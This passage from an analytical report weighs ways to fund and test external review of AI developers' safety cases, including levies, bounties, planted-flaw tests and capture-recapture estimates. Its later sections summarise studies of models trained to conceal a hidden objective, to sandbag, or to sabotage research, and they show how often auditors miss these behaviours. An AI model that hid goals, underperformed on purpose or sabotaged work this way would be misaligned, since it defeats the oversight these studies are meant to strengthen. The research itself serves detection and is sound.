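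An insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. A review that halved this chance would save society an expected $50 million a year, but would save the insurer only $500,000. The insurer might therefore refuse to pay $1 million for the review, even though the expected benefit to society in one year would be fifty times that price.

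Raising the compulsory cover to $10 billion would increase the insurer's expected saving to $5 million, enough to make the review worth buying. But few insurers could pay a claim of that size, and if one went bankrupt, victims would be left uncompensated for most of the damage. It is also harder to require insurers by law to sell cover than to require developers to buy it.

A liability insurer also has little interest in harms whose cause would be hard to prove, because it pays only if a court would hold the developer responsible. It has a commercial reason to keep a good review secret, since its competitors could use the findings to set their prices. Insurance seems best suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent leaking a customer's files, where an insurer soon learns from claims whether it judged the risk well. For catastrophic risks, compulsory insurance would need to be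 combined with money from someone who cares about the whole loss.

### What reviewers accept from developers

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on taking developers' money. METR relies on donations, none of them from AI companies. Its supporters include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier METR statement that developers have given it free use of their models and computing credits.

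METR has tightened its rules on individual donors. It was once willing to accept gifts from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR's *Why donate?* says it now refuses any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This closes a loophole, because an employee who owns shares in a developer could have nearly the same interests as the company.

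Free model use is a significant exception, since a single investigation can need $400,000 worth of it. A developer could reduce this help after a harsh report without changing the reviewer's salary. A funder can solve much of the problem by giving reviewers a budget to buy model use at the public price. That would not help with unreleased models, which only the developer can supply.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. Its policy document, *Our norms*, forbids payment that depends on the result. It also bars Apollo from taking other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not work on evaluating that developer. Apollo describes charging developers as suitable until the field develops better mechanisms.

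Apollo's policy is practical because developers pay for checks on their own products, and donors can spend their money elsewhere. But a reviewer paid a fixed fee can still hope for another contract, and that hope created the $90,000 incentive in the earlier example. METR's policy removes the fee, though the reviewer can still hope to be invited back. For a single important review, a funder should prefer METR's approach. Donations may not be enough to review every large developer every year. Developers would then have to contribute through some arrangement that gives them less control.

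### A levy on developers' revenue

A levy makes every developer contribute to a common fund, so none can leave the others to pay. If the developers it covered had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1%, too small for most customers to notice, would raise $100 million. That is more than the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute, which is £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The institute is one of the largest public bodies in the field, and it does much besides reviewing.

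At the earlier estimate of $300,000 to review a confidential safety case, $100 million would pay for 333 reviews a year. Each review takes about six person-months, so this would require 167 full-time reviewers, compared with METR's 25 technical staff. No fund could hire that many competent people quickly. A levy of 0.01% would be a more sensible starting point. It would raise $10 million, enough for 33 reviews by 17 full-time reviewers, and the rate could rise as training programmes produced more reviewers.

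The fund should not spend money on reviewing each developer in proportion to what that developer pays in. A company that gives away a powerful model might have little revenue, but its safety case could deserve more attention than that of a rival with ten times the sales.

Brundage and colleagues suggest either an industry body or an independent entity could administer a levy. An industry body would know more about the technology, but developers would then regain as a group the powers they had lost individually. An independent board would be safer. Its members could come from regulators, insurers, customers and universities, with one or two developers as non-voting advisers. The board would choose which claims to review, set a standard fee, and draw a team by lot from qualified reviewers.

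With only four qualified teams, each would still review the same developer often, but what it wrote in its reports would not affect when it was assigned there again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may suit complex work in which an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For AI, a team might stay with one developer for two or three years before the next draw.

Developers could still capture such a fund by several routes:

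- They could object to teams they dislike until only lenient ones remained. The board should accept objections only for a specific conflict of interest, and publish them.
- They could lobby for a lower levy after a harsh report. Lawmakers could fix the rate for five years at a time.
- They could hire the board's staff. A waiting period of a year or two would weaken the temptation to please a future employer.
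- They could rely on the board's own interest in their success. If a critical review delayed $5 billion of sales, a 0.1% levy would bring in $5 million less. A budget fixed in advance, with a reserve for bad years, would break this link.

A levy set by law can include a duty to admit the assigned reviewers, as Gujarat's system does, while a voluntary fund has to secure that access by contract.

A philanthropist could test the idea without waiting for a law. Five developers might each put $3 million into an account that an independent trustee controls, and agree to accept whichever review teams the trustee assigns. The $15 million would cover ten reviews a year for five years. The developers would pay in full at the start, so one that withdrew after a harsh report would not get its money back, and the trustee could spend it on reviewing the others.

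## Combining the methods and testing whether they find flaws

Even if no developer controls a trustee's money, the trustee has to decide which kinds of scrutiny to buy. The five methods catch different flaws and tend to fail in different ways.

| Method | Flaws it catches best | Access it needs | What a reviewer earns if nothing is wrong | Cost of judging | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
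| Bounty | Failures that anyone can reproduce | The product, as customers use it | Nothing | Low if a machine can grade attempts, otherwise high | Bad reports swamp the judges, or nobody tries hard |
| Replication payment | Errors in data, code and statistics | The data and code, or the model for a new trial | The full fee | Low, if everyone agrees on a standard beforehand | Developers share only the evidence they are sure of |
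| Prize | Gaps in a published argument | The published text | The prize, if the entry is among the best | Moderate, because experts must read every entry | The sponsor rewards a criticism and then ignores it |
| Subsidised adversarial review | Gaps in a long or confidential argument | The unredacted text, its evidence and staff | The full fee | High, because a careless review can look like a clean result | The review comes too late to affect the release |
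| Audit mandate | Facts hidden inside the company | Records, logs and staff | The full fee | High, because somebody has to check the auditor | The auditor confirms that the developer followed a weak policy |

In the invented hacking case, exposing the leaky filters, the short trial and the exemption for large customers would take more than one method. One method can also guide another. A team that has read the whole safety case can tell the funder which safeguard the argument depends on most, and the funder can then offer a bounty for defeating that safeguard.

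### Planting errors for reviewers to find

A review that finds no flaws is more reassuring when the reviewers are good at finding them. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a team that catches 80% of such flaws finds none, the chance falls to about 5%. If the team catches only 20% of them, the chance falls to about 17%, so the funder has learned very little.

The funder can't learn the detection rate from the review alone, because a short list of flaws may mean either that the argument is sound or that the team was careless. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes two ways to measure this rate in software. A company can plant flaws and count how many its testers find, or it can have a second team search the same code and count how many of the first team's flaws it also finds.

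Medical editors have tested reviewers by planting flaws in a paper. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to that average.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, got similar results from 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a British medical journal. They sent each reviewer three papers with nine major errors in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the total. Some reviewers took a short training course after the first paper, but it had little effect.

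Such figures may understate what reviewers notice. One reviewer of a BMJ paper with eight planted errors wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. That explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who were willing to see the paper published, however. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper mentioned its biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which was the error reviewers caught most often.

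*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could find deliberate flaws in AI safety studies. One researcher carried out ten new studies honestly, then produced twelve sabotaged versions that reached misleading conclusions. The sabotaged versions contained 33 deliberate flaws in total, such as a poor choice of method or a selective account of the results. Twenty-five auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each study they examined. They had the full record of the work and help from AI, and they were allowed to run experiments.

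On average, an auditor fully identified 17% of the flaws in the work they examined and partly identified another 9%. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by anyone. In one sabotaged study, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none of the five noticed the other two major flaws.

The auditors also suspected honest work. A suspicion threshold that flagged 51% of the audits of sabotaged studies would also have flagged 31% of the audits of honest ones. A funder who measures only how many flaws a team finds will favour teams that object to everything.

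A team that spends months on a safety case would probably have a detection rate above 17%. The auditors had an hour and a half, and an expert who knew the honest result was trying to mislead them, whereas most flaws in real safety cases are presumably honest mistakes. Still, the 40% assumed in the earlier example of a review's value looks optimistic for a single reviewer. At 17%, that review would be worth $850,000 instead of $2 million, which is still more than its $400,000 fee.

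### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a flaw in a model instead of a document. They trained the model to pursue the objective of exploiting weaknesses in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

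Anthropic later gave AI agents the same problem. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it 42% of the time. Success depended on tools for examining the model's internal activity and for searching its training data. Customers have neither, so this is good evidence that inside access matters. But Anthropic had also used this exercise to develop the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be elsewhere.

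More access to a model does not always help an investigator find its flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses, identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used another AI to write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity did worse than that, and some did worse than chatting alone. The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

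Permission to retrain a model was more useful in an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

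Retraining on a single worked example made both sandbagging models perform at their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A reviewer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, which makes permission to retrain worth negotiating for.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier test at Anthropic. Three of the five models sabotaged the company's work and made no effort to hide it. One person, working with an AI auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations. A funder who buys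 automated review should therefore also pay somebody to read the most suspicious material directly.

The auditors got everything right when the saboteurs were careless, but did worse than guessing when other researchers had worked hard to fool them. So a detection rate means little unless the funder knows what kind of flaw the reviewers were looking for and how well it was hidden.

### Planting flaws in a safety case

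A gap in a safety argument is harder to verify than a pollution reading in Gujarat, but if somebody planted the gap, at least one person knows it is there. A funder could run such a test in four steps:

1. An independent person alters a copy of a safety case. In the hacking case, they might delete two successful amateurs from the results, or extend the setting to customers who have no filters.
2. The funder tells reviewers that some of the documents they receive contain planted flaws, but not which ones or how many.
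3. The person who planted the flaws marks the reviewers' list. Shenoy and colleagues counted a flaw as fully identified only if the auditor's proposed correction would have fixed it, which is a sensible standard. The marker also counts objections to parts of the case that are sound.
4. The marker reveals the planted flaws before anybody can act on the altered version.

If reviewers find four of ten planted flaws, their measured detection rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. Narrowing that to ten percentage points either side would take about 90 planted flaws. No single safety case could contain that many and remain believable, so the funder would have to combine results from many reviews.

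Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified any of the flaws in the two attacks rated hardest to catch. Whoever plants flaws for a funder should include some they expect the reviewers to miss.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Capture-recapture, the other way to measure detection, needs no planted flaws. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate the number of undiscovered faults, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

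Suppose team A finds 12 flaws in a safety case and team B, working separately, finds 10. Six flaws are on both lists, so the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws. Team B found six of team A's 12, which suggests that team B catches about half of the flaws in the case. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, there are about 20 altogether, and both teams missed four. In general,

estimated total = a × b ÷ m,

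where a and b are the numbers of flaws that the two teams found and m is the number that both found. A version for small counts, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, gives (13 × 11 ÷ 7) − 1, or about 19.4. Chance alone makes either figure uncertain. Even if every assumption held, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

The most doubtful assumption is that team B is as likely to find a flaw that team A missed as one that team A caught. Suppose the case also contains ten flaws in how the company controls changes to its software, and neither team knows enough about the subject to notice them. Neither team's list would change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30. The teams would believe they had found 80% of the flaws when they had found only 53%.

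The estimate can be too low even if there is no subject that both teams ignore. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of ten obvious flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. Each team would find about 11 flaws, with about eight in common, so the formula would estimate a total of about 15, when there are 30.

Shenoy and colleagues' results suggest this happens in practice. With half credit for partial answers, one human audit scored about 22%. Two together scored 34%, below the 39% expected if every audit had the same independent chance of catching every flaw. For Claude Fable 5.1, the best AI auditor, one report scored 37% and two together scored 45.5%, far below the 60% expected under the same assumption. Running the same AI model twice is therefore a poor substitute for using two teams.

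Other errors make the estimate too high. If three of team A's 12 flaws are not real, team B will presumably never find them, and the estimate should be 9 × 10 ÷ 6 = 15, not 20. The estimate also rises if the judges miss that two differently worded criticisms describe the same flaw, or if the funder tells the teams to look in different places. Hiring a second team with different expertise is usually better because it will find more flaws, but its overlap with the first team is then a less reliable guide to how many flaws both missed.

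The user cannot tell from the calculation when it has gone wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used a related method to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from three incomplete logs. When the logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. In one simulation, Theodoro made records of actions that one of the logs could not capture about a fifth more likely to go missing. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before.

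*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models*, a study of software inspections, found that these estimates tend to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, it recommends a method that accounts for some faults being harder to find than others. A funder with two teams should check that the flaws are real and correctly matched, and then treat the estimate of 20 as a rough minimum. Both teams also have to review the same version of the safety case, or a flaw repaired between the two reviews will look like one that team B missed.

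### A $10 million programme for one developer

Suppose a funder has $10 million a year to spend on scrutinising one developer's risk report. The report contains four main arguments, about hacking, biological weapons, sabotage by the AI and automated research. The developer has agreed to give reviewers inside access. The amounts below are illustrative, but use cost estimates from earlier sections where possible.

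| Use of the money | Amount | What it buys | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims and agreeing terms | $0.3 million | A list of checkable claims, a signed contract and a quick search for missing information | Month 1 |
| Subsidised adversarial review | $3.0 million | Ten reviews at $300,000 each | Months 2 to 5, then after major updates |
| Inside audit | $2.0 million | A $1 million audit of company records, and two people working inside the company all year | From month 2 |
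| Replication payments | $1.2 million | Rechecks of existing data for $300,000, and three large new trials at $300,000 each | Rechecks in month 2, trials from month 5 |
| Bounties | $0.8 million | Rewards for defeating the safeguards that the arguments depend on | From month 6 |
| Prizes | $0.3 million | Two contests on the published version of the report | After publication |
| Judging | $1.0 million | Sorting bounty reports, judging prize entries and testing reviewers with planted flaws | All year |
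| Checking repairs | $1.0 million | Forty retests at $25,000 each | From month 5 |
| Reserve | $0.4 million | Whatever the first findings make urgent | When needed |

Adversarial review gets the largest share because a gap in the reasoning can make good evidence irrelevant. Two teams would separately review each of the four arguments so that the funder can compare their lists. This takes eight of the ten reviews, and the other two would cover new versions of the report.

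The inside audit comes next because without it, reviewers have to trust the developer's account of the facts. Prizes and bounties get less funding because their participants can't see the confidential parts of the report.

Doing the work in this order prevents waste. Rechecking existing data is cheap, so it can start early, but a trial with 400 amateurs should wait until reviewers have agreed that its result would settle a question. Bounties should wait until the developer has dealt with the failures it already knows about. The funder should commit only the first $0.3 million before the developer signs the contract.

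Judging and repair checks take a fifth of the budget, and a funder will be tempted to cut them. Sorting 2,000 bounty reports would use about $450,000 of the judging money, at three hours per report and $75 an hour. Another $450,000 would cover building the altered safety cases and paying reviewers to examine them, and $100,000 would pay the prize judges. The developer makes the repairs at its own expense, but someone else has to confirm that they work.

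Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The reviews, the inside team and the checks on repairs would need about nine full-time specialists, equivalent to more than a third of METR's technical staff. A new programme should probably start at $3 million or $4 million and grow as it finds competent people. At full size, a programme with a one-in-five chance of preventing a dangerous decision would be worth funding if that decision would have cost more than $50 million.

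The mix should change with the circumstances. The table compares the original budget with two alternatives, in millions of dollars.

| Use of the money | Original budget | Developer refuses inside access | AI makes flaws cheap to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing claims and agreeing terms | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Subsidised adversarial review | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Inside audit | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Replication payments | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
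| Bounties | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Prizes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Judging | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Checking repairs | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Reserve | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

If the developer refuses inside access, the funder can still pay for reviews of the published report, new trials of the public product, and larger bounties and prizes, but these only partly replace inside access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that querying a model cannot efficiently cover the range of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* shows that reviewers of a published argument also cannot tell whether missing work was never done or was done but not published.

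For this reason, the second budget leaves $2.3 million in reserve. Spending it on more outside testing would add little, and the developer could then point to a $10 million programme that had found nothing serious. The funder should announce that the money is available for an inside review, and publish the developer's refusal.

If AI reviewers make flaws cheap to find, the funder should spend less on searching and more on checking whether the findings are right and the repairs work. In Shenoy and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, compared with 17% for the human auditors, even though it could not run experiments. With only ten studies, that difference could be due to chance. Humans and AI systems also caught different flaws, and even together, their reports did not fully identify 13 of the 33. The third budget therefore still includes $2 million for people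 to review the arguments.

That budget also gives more to the inside audit, because better AI cannot examine records that nobody has given it. Replication funding stays the same but goes almost entirely to new trials, since a machine can recheck the old data for a few dollars. Cheaper searching also produces more false or trivial reports, as curl's maintainers discovered, so judging reports costs more in total even if each one takes less time.

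### Measures of success and how people can game them

After a year, the funder will want to know whether the programme is working. Four measures are fairly easy to collect, but people whose pay or reputation depends on a measure have a reason to improve the number without improving anything else. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against such gaming. The safeguards below are suggestions that nobody seems to have tested on AI reviews.

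| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws confirmed | Reviewers split one flaw into five or report trivial ones | Count flaws by the repair they need, and grade their severity |
| Decisions changed | The developer presents a delay it had already planned as a response to the review | Record the developer's plans before the review starts |
| Time to repair | The developer applies a superficial fix, or declares that the flaw was never a flaw | Stop the clock only when an independent retest succeeds |
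| Claims withdrawn or narrowed | The developer starts with exaggerated claims so that it can retreat from them, or narrows a claim until it covers hardly any customers | Check whether the remaining claim still covers how people use the product |

An average repair time can mislead even when nobody is cheating. If a developer fixes nine minor flaws in a week each and leaves the worst one open all year, an average that includes only completed repairs is one week. So the funder should also publish how many serious flaws are still open and how long the oldest has been open.

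The number of confirmed flaws is especially hard to interpret. If a team that catches 20% of flaws confirms ten, there were probably about 50, and the developer still has about 40 to find. If a team that catches 80% confirms two, there were probably two or three. The second team has a shorter list but leaves far fewer flaws unfound. The funder can use planted flaws to learn which situation it is in, provided that the person who plants them keeps varying the type of flaw. Otherwise, reviewers will learn to recognise that person's habits.

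None of the four measures rewards reviewers for confirming a sound claim. If the funder renews contracts based on flaws found, a team that reviews a good safety case has a reason to invent objections. The funder can instead renew contracts based on detection and false-alarm rates, and publish both figures beside every verdict. A customer could then see that a claim had passed a review by a team that usually catches half of the planted flaws and wrongly objects to one sound claim in ten.
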